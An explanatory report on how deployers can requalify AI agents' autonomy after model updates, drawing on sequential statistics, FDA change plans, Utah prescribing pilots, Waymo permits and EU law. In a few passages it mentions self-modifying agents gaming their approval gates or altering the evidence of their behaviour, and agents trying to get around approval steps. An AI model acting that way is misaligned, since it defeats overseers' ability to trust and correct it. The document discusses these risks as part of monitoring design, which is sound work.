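When an agent's safety score falls too far, the software also restores the last version that passed its tests. This rollback is possible only while the vendor still offers the old model. It changes which version handles the next case, but it does not recover a payment or restore a deleted account. To undo those actions, the deployer needs a record of the state before each one, which the AWS pattern keeps, and the actions must be reversible.

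For coding agents, *Soei* proposes five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. Each level above the lowest requires evidence. For example, an agent that runs several sessions and sub-agents would need independent proof for at least 95% of the tasks it reports as complete. In the study's records of 45 sessions by one developer, only 42% of tasks reported as complete had such proof. The true figure may be lower, because the prototype could detect that a check had run but not whether the code had passed it. The prototype only observes, and does not implement the proposed levels or automatic demotion.

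That 42% is a practical obstacle, because continuous adjustment needs a steady supply of outcomes and more than half of the agent's finished tasks in this sample had none. Most deployers would probably have to improve their checking before automating anything that depends on it.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A deployer that adjusts autonomy continuously checks the data repeatedly, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the deployer uses it once. With ten evenly spaced checks of normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. A deployer that demoted agents at the first significant result would therefore demote many good ones.

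Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe tests that stay valid however often someone looks. The idea is to treat evidence as winnings in a betting game. Suppose the deployer wants an alarm if the agent's failure rate exceeds 1%. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets, case by case, that the rate is really 3%. After each reviewed case it multiplies its money by

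$$\frac{0.03}{0.01} = 3 \;\text{ after a failure, or }\; \frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.98 \;\text{ after a success}$$

If the true rate is 1% or less, the deployer can't expect to make money from the game. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. The deployer can therefore check after every case and raise the alarm at $20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%. Three failures in the first 17 cases would be enough to raise the alarm.

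The same method works for promotion if the deployer bets that the rate is lower than 1%. Betting everything on a rate of zero reaches $20 after 299 clean cases, the number from the rule of three, but a single failure loses all the money. A more cautious bet on a rate of 0.2% needs 373 clean cases, and a failure adds about 200 more. With the cautious bet, the deployer doesn't have to decide beforehand how many failures to tolerate, but needs 74 extra cases when nothing goes wrong.

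These tests are very fast at high volume. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe their use at Netflix. Developers there had been checking ordinary tests repeatedly during staged rollouts, which produced false alarms. The new tests took about 65 seconds to detect a version that was slower to start playing videos, and about 11 seconds to detect one that stopped some devices from playing them at all. The old method would have taken 30 minutes or more. But detection time depends on how many events arrive, and Lindon and colleagues note that it is longer for rarely used devices. It would also be longer for an agent that handles only 40 cases a day.

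A long clean record can also delay the alarm. In the betting example, the deployer loses about 2% of its money each time the agent succeeds. After 2,995 clean cases it has almost nothing left, and the agent would have to fail 59 times in a row to set off the alarm. The deployer should therefore start again with a new dollar for each model version. To catch a decline partway through a version's life, it needs a change-detection method, such as the one in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which reacts sooner to more harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should ignore harmless changes. Otherwise the agent could lose its autonomy merely because a new model words its replies differently.

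### How long a decline goes unnoticed

Even a perfect test can't detect failures until they happen and someone sees them. If an updated agent handles 40 cases a day and fails in 1% of them, a failure occurs every 2.5 days on average. If staff review a tenth of the cases, they see a failure about every 25 days. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

| Failure rate | Average time between failures | Average time between failures that staff see |
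|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 hours | 2.5 days |
| 1% | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| 0.1% | 25 days | 250 days |
| 0.01% | 250 days | 2,500 days |

If a version has a 0.1% failure rate, a deployer that keeps it for 180 days has about an even chance of replacing it before staff see it fail.

If staff notice one in ten of an agent's failures, an average of nine go unseen before they notice the first, whatever the failure rate. That average depends only on the share of cases staff review and the share of failures they catch in those cases. If they review a tenth of cases and catch half the failures in them, the average is 19. Before choosing continuous adjustment, a deployer can therefore ask whether it could accept 10 or 20 of the agent's typical failures. It could probably accept that many misfiled emails, but it might not accept that many wrongly closed accounts.

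One failure isn't usually enough to justify a demotion either. In the betting example, an agent whose failure rate has risen to 3% sets off the alarm after about 260 reviewed cases on average. That takes six or seven days if staff review every case. If they review a tenth, it takes about 65 days, and the agent fails nearly 80 times before the alarm. At the 2026 average of one new Claude Opus model every 57 days, a deployer that adopts each one would typically have moved to the next version by then.

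The deployer can shorten the wait by reviewing more cases right after an update, when a decline is most likely. It knows the date of each planned update, so it could review every case for the first two weeks and then return to reviewing a tenth of them. At a failure rate of 1%, staff would have five or six failures to examine from those two weeks. This amounts to a short requalification period, and a continuous scheme is hard to defend without one.

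Failures are much easier to handle when someone notices and reports them. In the example, if customers complain about every mistake, the deployer learns of one every 2.5 days without reviewing anything. But people often report only some kinds of failure. Customers will complain if the agent wrongly refuses them a refund, but not if it gives them one they don't deserve. A scheme that relies on complaints would therefore demote an agent that is too strict but not one that is too generous.

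Continuous adjustment therefore suits work where errors are frequent enough to count, quickly noticed and easy to reverse. Good examples are a coding agent whose changes go through automated tests and an agent that sorts support requests for staff who can re-sort them. Continuous adjustment works poorly when errors are rare, because the evidence comes too late, and even worse when they are hidden, because the evidence may never come. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so hidden errors may not become easier to find as models improve.

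Demoting an agent quickly does little about irreversible errors, because the harm is done by the time its score falls. Actions that risk such errors still need limits in the harness or human approval, whatever the agent's score.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some agents change their own prompts, save lessons to memory or write new skills as they work. Such an agent may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, without any new release from the vendor or change by the deployer. There is no obvious point at which to requalify it, so continuous adjustment seems to be the only choice.

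Shajari treats each such change like a model swap. If a trading agent learns a new way to execute orders, the evaluation of its old way is still valid for that method but doesn't cover the new one. Shajari proposes deciding whether the change may take effect at all, and then how much authority the changed agent gets. The change stays in quarantine until both are settled. Nobody has built this part of the scheme, and it doesn't specify which changes should count, which is the granularity problem that Hu and colleagues raised. If saved notes don't count, for example, an agent could change a great deal without losing any authority.

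In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) of JPMorgan Chase tried to use statistics to make the first decision. The paper's coding agent keeps its model fixed but can edit its harness. For each proposed edit, a gate runs the agent with and without the edit on the same tasks. It accepts the edit only if a cautious estimate of the gain, minus a penalty for how much the edit changes the agent's results, is not below a small tolerance.

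One round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other mechanisms together, so Sengupta switched it off for the main experiments. The gate was also very strict, accepting no edits in a separate run where it was the only mechanism on. That run solved 36 of 52 programming tasks, while a run with every mechanism off solved 29. Since the gate had changed nothing, the two runs tested essentially the same agent, and the difference of seven tasks was probably luck. With every mechanism except the gate on, the system solved 34 tasks, five more than with every mechanism off. That gain is smaller than the seven-task difference, so the experiment doesn't establish that the agent improved itself. Sengupta acknowledges that each result comes from a single run.

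Frequent edits also increase the evidence needed to approve each new one. To keep the total risk of accepting a bad edit within 5%, the gate allows a smaller risk for each edit than for the one before. If a deployer used the same schedule to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, the first edit would need about 3,500 clean cases and the hundredth about 11,900. At 40 cases a day, testing the hundredth edit would take almost ten months, which is far too long for an agent that edits itself daily.

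The mathematical guarantees are uncertain too, because they come from settings where the learner doesn't influence the data it learns from. A self-modifying agent affects which situations it meets and sometimes writes its own tests, so it may find edits that pass the gate without making it better. Sengupta describes the guarantees for such agents as open conjectures.

A more practical answer is to version these agents. The harness can queue the agent's proposed changes, and the deployer can apply them together once a month under a new version number. The deployer can then test each new version like any other update and roll it back if necessary. The agent learns more slowly, but between monthly updates it has a fixed configuration that a record can describe.

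Some memory can stay live. A note that a customer prefers email affects one customer, while a note that anyone who mentions a lawyer should get a full refund changes how the agent does its job. The deployer could let the agent save the first kind freely and queue the second. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a note about one customer can contain an instruction that the agent later applies to others. The permissions, the stored tests and the log must stay where the agent can't edit them, or it could change the evidence along with its behaviour.

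## Medical software and driverless cars that keep their approval through updates

Some regulators already let software keep its permission to act when its maker changes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain updates to medical AI before the maker builds them. Utah lets AI systems prescribe medicines with less physician review as good results accumulate, and California moves driverless cars through a series of permits.

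### Updates the FDA approves in advance

A company normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device sold in the United States in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, that could mean a submission for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress wrote into law an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

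The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. The December 2024 version explains the three parts of a plan in detail. The first part lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The second is a protocol specifying the data, retraining method, tests and pass criteria for each change, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

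| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data from the same kinds of patient and input, to improve accuracy | Often |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Often |
| Use for a particular subgroup of the patients already covered, after retraining on more of their data | Sometimes |
| A change in the conditions or patients the device is meant for | Rarely |
| A new intended use | No |

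The FDA wants the plan to list a few specific changes that the maker can test. The plan should also state how often the maker expects to update, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan, or if it cannot follow the plan's methods or meet its pass criteria. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can break the law on selling devices.

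This approach has an advantage over deciding case by case, because the maker commits to the pass criteria before seeing the new version. A company that has already built an update and wants to release it has an incentive to call the criteria too strict, but it can't easily change them, since changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. Committing to criteria in advance also solves the earlier problem of an agent's own team deciding which updates are minor.

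The rules also limit drift. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorised before those changes. A later version can be used only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. A deployer takes the same precaution by comparing each new model with the version the agent was running when it built its record.

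### One plan in use

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA had authorised a plan for future changes along with the original device, so the maker could release the update without a new submission.

The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). The maker tested it only on patients whose data had not been used in training. The maker also had to confirm that, in subgroups of patients, the new version was not worse than the previous one by more than an agreed margin.

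The fixed targets limit how far small losses can add up. If a device starts at 90% sensitivity with a minimum of 87%, and each update loses an allowed one percentage point, the fourth update fails even though it passes its comparison with the previous version. But because these targets measure overall performance, they could miss an update that helps most patients and harms a small group. The subgroup comparison is meant to catch such an update. A deployer can use both kinds of test for an agent.

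Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The paper counted plans, not updates, so some of the 28 devices may never have changed. Fibresolve is evidence that a maker can update a device under a plan, but neither study measures how often a plan lets a bad update through.

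A new general-purpose model would be hard to fit into the first part of an FDA plan. Fibresolve's maker knows what it is retraining and why, but a deployer that moves its agent to the next Claude Opus can't list what will change in the agent's judgement, because even the vendor doesn't know. The deployer can still write the second part, the protocol, months before the new model exists. For the shop's refund agent, the protocol might allow at most four new failures in 1,000 replayed cases, none involving a deleted account, and then require two weeks in shadow mode. If the model fails any of these criteria, refunds need approval again.

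### Utah's staged review of AI prescribing

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule so that a company can try an AI product under supervision. In October 2026, the state approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

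Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage of such a pilot. A company can apply to move on only if its AI and the physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stop", a rule requiring it to block a patient or refer them to a person. The Office describes the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases, whereas Bruce reports a weekly sample. Nolla's AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and may not treat minors, pregnant patients or people with severe acne. The Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months from the day the product becomes available.

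In two earlier pilots, AI only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic's AI renews nearly 200 common medicines, and Legion Health's renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set Legion agreement targets of above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000.

| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Long-term checks |
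|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

These samples are small. By the rule of three, 100 patients without an error rule out only error rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out rates above 0.6%. Legion's targets allow up to four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000, so the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second. The state can accept this uncertainty partly because it has limited the harm a mistake can do. None of the lists includes controlled substances, and patients can usually stop using an unsuitable acne cream easily.

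When the AI and the physician disagree, the physician may be the one who is wrong, so Doctronic grades each disagreement by the risk to the patient. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published about three months after launch, the cases reported so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious incident. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found potential weaknesses.

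In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because the pilot was still in its first phase and physicians were reviewing every renewal. The pilot agreement was then six months old. Anthropic released three Opus models in those six months, so a company that adopted each one could have changed models three times before its AI earned any autonomy.

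### Whether a new model restarts Utah's count

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* counts patients "processed through the system" and has no clause that restarts the count when the model changes. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It describes the product as a multi-agent AI system but does not name the models inside it.

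In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic planned to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly update its clinical guidelines and safety settings during the pilot. The system that handles the 1,250th patient may therefore differ from the one that handled the first. The monthly reports must include the numbers of renewals accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed, but the agreement doesn't require these figures to be broken down by model version.

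The Office can order a restart. It can prescribe additional safeguards, ask for more information or end the agreement at any time for any reason. But it would first have to find out about the new model and decide that it mattered, and the agreement makes neither step automatic.

For Nolla and similar pilots, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event automatically brings back full physician review, and the company must report it within 24 hours. The Office's published list of triggers does not include a new model. If a company replaced its model after the 500th patient and nobody ordered a restart, the new model would begin work with physicians checking only a sample.

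The Office has no rule for evidence that comes from an older model, even though it limits how far evidence carries from one medicine to another. Doctronic's AI could originally move to the second phase after 250 cases across all medicines. Now each group of medicines moves separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, so good results with blood-pressure tablets no longer count as evidence about antidepressants. If there were nine groups, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced, and a group of rarely used medicines might never reach 250. The Office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

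Such a rule would take little work at this scale. Returning a new model to prior approval for Nolla's first 100 patients would require two physicians to do 100 reviews each. Those reviews would catch an update that had made the AI much worse. With a 10% error rate, physicians would expect to see ten errors before the AI sent any prescriptions on its own. The reviews would not rule out rare errors.

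### California's permits and the freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles also grants permits in stages. One permit allows testing with a safety driver, another allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third allows deployment to the public. A separate state commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Each approval covers only specified conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, and the company needs permission to extend them.

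The company does not have to bring back safety drivers after a routine software update inside that domain. Permission therefore depends mainly on where and how the cars drive, and much less on which software version they run. This makes frequent updates workable, but it relies on the company to test each release well and on the state to step in when something goes wrong.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, providing more than half a million rides a week.

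The state withdrew permission only for the kind of road where the problem had appeared, much as a deployer might stop a refund agent from handling gift-card orders if it fails only on those. This makes sense only if the cause is confined to that domain. A car that misreads a construction closure on a freeway might do the same on a city street, where it would be driving more slowly but near more pedestrians. A regulator or deployer should check whether the other domains share the cause before leaving them open. Faults in Waymo's cars weren't always quick to fix, either. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which had no fix yet.

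### When records from several versions can be pooled

In the same month as the ban, Waymo could point to an excellent safety record. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those miles come from many versions of the software. If version $i$ drove $m_i$ miles with a crash rate of $\lambda_i$, the pooled rate is

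$$\lambda_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The pooled figure is an average weighted by miles, so a new version that has driven few miles hardly affects it. The table shows what the figure would be if all earlier versions had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and the latest version were worse.

| Latest version's crash rate | Pooled figure if it drove 10 million of the 270 million miles | Pooled figure if it drove 50 million |
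|---|---|---|
| Same as earlier versions | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Half the human rate | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Same as human drivers | 79% fewer | 67% fewer |

So a version no safer than a human driver could be on the road while the pooled record still looked excellent. Nothing suggests that this has happened at Waymo, but the pooled figure could not rule it out.

Pooling the records of many versions is sound for judging the company. A legislator deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, or an insurer setting a price for the coming year, wants to know how safe Waymo's releases tend to be, and many releases are better evidence of that than one. The same record is much weaker evidence that the latest version is safe. To use it that way, someone has to show that the new version is unlikely to be worse than the old one, as Zhao and colleagues' formula for replaced software requires.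 In their example, an assessor who is 99% certain that the new version is no worse needs 19 million further miles, and one who is 80% certain needs 170 million. If Waymo's rides averaged five miles, its fleet would take under eight weeks to drive the first distance and about 16 months to drive the second.

The versions also need to have faced similar conditions, because a record built mostly on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways. A crash count can also miss dangerous behaviour. The Waymo cars that entered the closure caused no collision, so they would not have changed the company's injury-crash rate, but California acted on what they did without waiting for an injury. Similarly, a deployer that counts only completed refunds and complaints could overlook an agent that tried and failed to get around an approval step.

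If a deployer has kept a separate count for each version, it can check whether pooling is reasonable. Suppose staff reviewed 2,000 cases for each of four versions of an agent and found 4, 3, 5 and 12 failures. The pooled rate is 24 in 8,000, or 0.3%, so each version should have had about six failures if they were all equally reliable. A standard test adds up the squared gaps between the actual and expected counts:

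$$\chi^2 = \frac{(4-6)^2 + (3-6)^2 + (5-6)^2 + (12-6)^2}{6} \approx 8.3$$

Differences this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the deployer should not pool the versions' records. Pooling would rule out a failure rate above 0.42%, while the latest version's record alone rules out only rates above 0.97%.

A test that finds no difference between versions is weaker evidence. If the latest version had only 200 reviewed cases, it could fail at three times the pooled rate and still have about a one-in-six chance of showing no failures. Early in a version's life, when the decision about its autonomy is most pressing, there are usually too few cases to tell whether it should be pooled with the others. The case for pooling must then rest on the tests the new version passed before release.

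### What is different about a general-purpose agent

Fibresolve answers one medical question, and Nolla's AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels, so their makers can define wrong answers in advance and count them. A general-purpose agent might both issue refunds and edit a database, and no single pass mark covers both tasks. Granting autonomy separately for each class of task, as the Utah office does with groups of medicines, would make an agent more like these medical systems, but would remove some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

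Failures are also easier to hide in ordinary office work. Companies in the Utah pilots must send the state monthly reports as well as the 24-hour ones, and outside auditors examine records of the AI's decisions. US rules require companies to report serious crashes involving automated cars. Most businesses that use agents have no comparable duty, so one deployer seldom learns that a new model has caused problems at another. A deployer can copy Utah's rule internally by listing the incidents that return an agent to full approval the same day, and it should add a change of model to that list.

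The hardest difference to work around is who controls the update. Waymo writes its own driving software and chooses when to release it. If a new version of Fibresolve fails its tests, the maker can keep selling the old one, which is how the plan is meant to work. A deployer that rents its model can't keep using the old version once the vendor retires it, and can then only fall back on human review or switch to a different model, which also needs testing. This could happen to a company in one of Utah's 12-month pilots if its vendor retired the model partway through.

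## Dividing requalification between vendors and deployers

A deployer that rents its model needs help from its suppliers after an update, because they know things about the new version that the deployer can't easily find out. They can also run some tests once for all their customers. But no supplier knows enough about a deployer's work to decide how much autonomy the deployer's agent should have.

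### What each party can know

| Party | What it knows | What it can test best | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | How it trained the new version and how it runs it | General behaviour, such as rule-breaking and resistance to attack | Whether the model's answers were right for a customer's business |
| Agent vendor | The harness, and the faults its customers report | The new model inside that harness | How the model vendor trained the model |
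| Deployer | Its own cases, its permissions and the cost of each mistake | The agent on its own work | Changes that neither vendor announces |

A prompt about a refund passes through the model vendor's servers, but the vendor rarely learns whether the customer deserved the money. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may, in turn, lack some of the vendor's information about that model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT models. Customers who rent a model through a cloud service have a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer.

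Some effects of an update appear only when several systems are used together. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may work less well even though it hasn't changed. Each vendor could test its own product thoroughly and miss the problem, but the hospital could find it by running both systems together.

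### Testing once or a thousand times

Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model and each spends 200 hours requalifying its agent after an update. Together they spend 200,000 hours, much of it on the same general tests. If the model vendor spends 5,000 hours on shared tests and each deployer then needs only 40 hours for local ones, the total falls to 45,000. With $N$ deployers, $h$ hours of separate testing each, $V$ hours of shared testing and $\ell$ hours of local testing each, sharing saves time when

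$$V + N\ell < Nh, \quad\text{or}\quad N > \frac{V}{h-\ell}$$

Here the right-hand side is 5,000/160, or about 31, so sharing reduces total work once there are at least 32 deployers. With 1,000 customers, the vendor's work comes to five hours per customer. Even if the vendor passed on the whole cost in its prices, each deployer would pay for 45 hours of work instead of 200.

The time saved depends on whether the shared tests resemble the deployers' work. If the tests are irrelevant to a deployer, it still has to do the full 200 hours, and it spends even more time if it discovers this only after finishing its 40 hours of local tests.

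| Deployers for whom the shared tests are relevant | Total hours if the others know at once | Total hours if the others find out late |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 75% | 85,000 | 95,000 |
| 50% | 125,000 | 145,000 |
| 20% | 173,000 | 205,000 |

In the worst case, shared tests cost more than separate testing if they are relevant to fewer than 22.5% of deployers. The vendor should therefore describe its test cases well enough for deployers to judge quickly whether the cases resemble their own.

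Fewer hours can also mean weaker evidence. At five minutes a case, 200 hours covers 2,400 cases, which can rule out a failure rate above about one in 800. Forty hours covers 480 cases, which can rule out only rates above about one in 160. The vendor's 5,000 hours would cover 60,000 cases, but a low failure rate on the vendor's cases doesn't establish a low rate on a particular shop's refunds.

A deployer with a good log can close most of this gap itself. In the earlier example, reviewing the disagreements from 2,995 replayed cases took about 12.5 hours. That leaves 27.5 of the 40 hours, enough to review another 330 cases in shadow mode. The vendor's tests are most useful for situations that logs rarely contain, such as deliberate attacks, rare tool faults and temptations to break a rule. A vendor that spent its 5,000 hours on ordinary customer-service questions would duplicate work that many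 deployers can do in little time.

Deployers also need results for the upgrade they are making. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, which allow ten upgrades from an older model to a newer one. A vendor that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor covers four of these upgrades. If the vendor instead runs every model on the same cases and keeps the result for each case, it can report on all ten without further runs.

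Finally, shared tests have to be good and their results reported honestly, because everyone who relies on them shares their mistakes. Suppose an update has a serious fault. If each of 1,000 deployers tests separately and has an 80% chance of finding it, about 200 will miss it. If they all rely on one shared test with a 90% chance of finding it, the average number who miss it falls to 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 miss it at once. In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, Sharma (2026), who leads model-risk work at Citigroup, warns that banks' reliance on a few AI vendors can create correlated risks across institutions and make each bank's own controls less effective.

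Local tests reduce this danger if deployers report what they find. If each of 1,000 deployers independently had a 1% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that at least one would notice it would be above 99.99%. The others benefit only if the vendor passes the warning on. A vendor has a commercial reason to play down faults in a new product, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, so some deployers will want outsiders to check the vendor's results.

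### Who should carry the duty

The case for making vendors responsible for requalification is that they decide when models change and can test them at the lowest cost. Many small deployers seem to assume that vendors already have this duty. The EU's AI law gives deployers duties of their own, but a compliance adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "that is the vendor's job" among the misconceptions he encounters at companies preparing for the law.

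Vendors only partly set the pace of updates, since many customers upgrade before they have to. A vendor has a stronger obligation to help with retesting when it retires a version, redirects requests to another model or changes a harness without asking than when a customer chooses to upgrade early.

Schnurr warns that vague or excessive duties could make suppliers unwilling to serve sensitive fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. He wrote both papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The risk is plausible, but he gives no example of a supplier withdrawing for this reason. The risk is a reason to define the vendor's duty narrowly, for instance as a fixed set of tests and disclosures for each release.

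Others place the main duty on deployers, who grant the autonomy and profit from it. US bank regulators take this view of the models their guidance covers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes each bank ultimately responsible for managing its own model risk, and applies the same principles to models that banks buy. FINOS's *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, part of an open-source catalogue of controls for the financial industry, advises firms to pin model versions, record them in a register and revalidate their agents after material changes.

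IT managers also appear to accept the job of retesting. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026), seven technology leaders discuss their challenges for 2027, including changing models and agents' permissions. Seven people can't speak for the industry, but the advice to retest comes from deployers, who would have to do the work.

A deployer can requalify its agents only if it knows what it is running. According to Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, only 10% of chief information officers can describe core governance information on request for every agent in production. Seventy per cent require human approval at each step, which limits the damage but leaves them far from earned autonomy. If such companies were solely responsible for requalification, they would do little testing until they had at least a list of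 their agents and the model version each one uses.

The two sides disagree less once the duty is split into parts. The model vendor is well placed to disclose changes and test general behaviour, and the agent vendor is well placed to test the new model in the harness. The deployer still has to decide whether to restore autonomy, because only the deployer knows what the agent is used for. A 0.5% rate of new failures may be acceptable for sorting emails but unacceptable for closing accounts.

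### EU rules on replacing a model

The EU's AI Act divides these duties, but its strictest rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

The Act gives most of the work to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. For an agent, that is usually the agent vendor. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. Under European Commission's *Article 43*, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. In most of the listed fields, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. (Amendments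 adopted in 2026 changed parts of this article, so providers should check the current wording.)

A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr applies this to a system that screens job applicants, where the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version and accuracy changes significantly. Whether the provider needs a new assessment depends on what it anticipated in the first one.

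The Act's explanatory text points towards a strict reading. European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a change of operating system among the changes that may affect compliance and so make the product a new system. If a new operating system can do that, a new model surely can. Schnurr argues for a narrower definition that excludes routine updates, because a very broad one could discourage companies from improving their products. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes should count.

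Planning ahead could avoid many new assessments, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices. The Act has an explicit exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance. A model swap isn't learning of that kind, so a provider would have to rely on the general definition, which excludes changes that the first assessment foresaw. The provider might specify that it will replace the model once a year and use the new one only if it passes certain tests. Nobody yet knows how much detail authorities will expect about a model that doesn't exist when the provider writes the plan.

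Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and this choice affects which companies bear the later burden. A broad assessment costs the agent vendor more at the start but spares it later assessments. If the first assessment is narrow, even a modest update could require a new one.

When a new assessment is necessary, the provider may not have to repeat all of it. The European Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, lets a company reuse tests and documents on aspects that a modification did not affect. This is a legal version of delta requalification, and it has the same weakness after a model swap.

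The duties can also move to the deployer, as European Commission's *Article 25* sets out:

| What happens | Who is then the provider | What others owe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent vendor replaces the model in its own high-risk system | The agent vendor, as before | The model vendor gives the help specified in a written agreement |
| A deployer makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system it bought | The deployer | The original provider cooperates |
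| A deployer turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants | The deployer | The original provider cooperates, unless it has clearly ruled out such use |

A deployer that installs a different model in a recruiting agent could therefore take on all the provider's obligations for that agent. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then, where relevant, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. A deployer that leaves the system alone has lighter duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, it must take measures to ensure that it uses the system in line with the provider's instructions.

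The Act is less helpful to a deployer that wants to know when its agent has changed. Schnurr finds that it has few rules on how companies in the supply chain should notify each other about modifications. It doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider. The written agreement between a model vendor and a high-risk provider could include a duty to notify, but the Act leaves the details to the two companies.

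He also suggests that authorities periodically check whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial change, much like the cumulative limit a deployer can set for itself. He notes that these checks would add to companies' costs.

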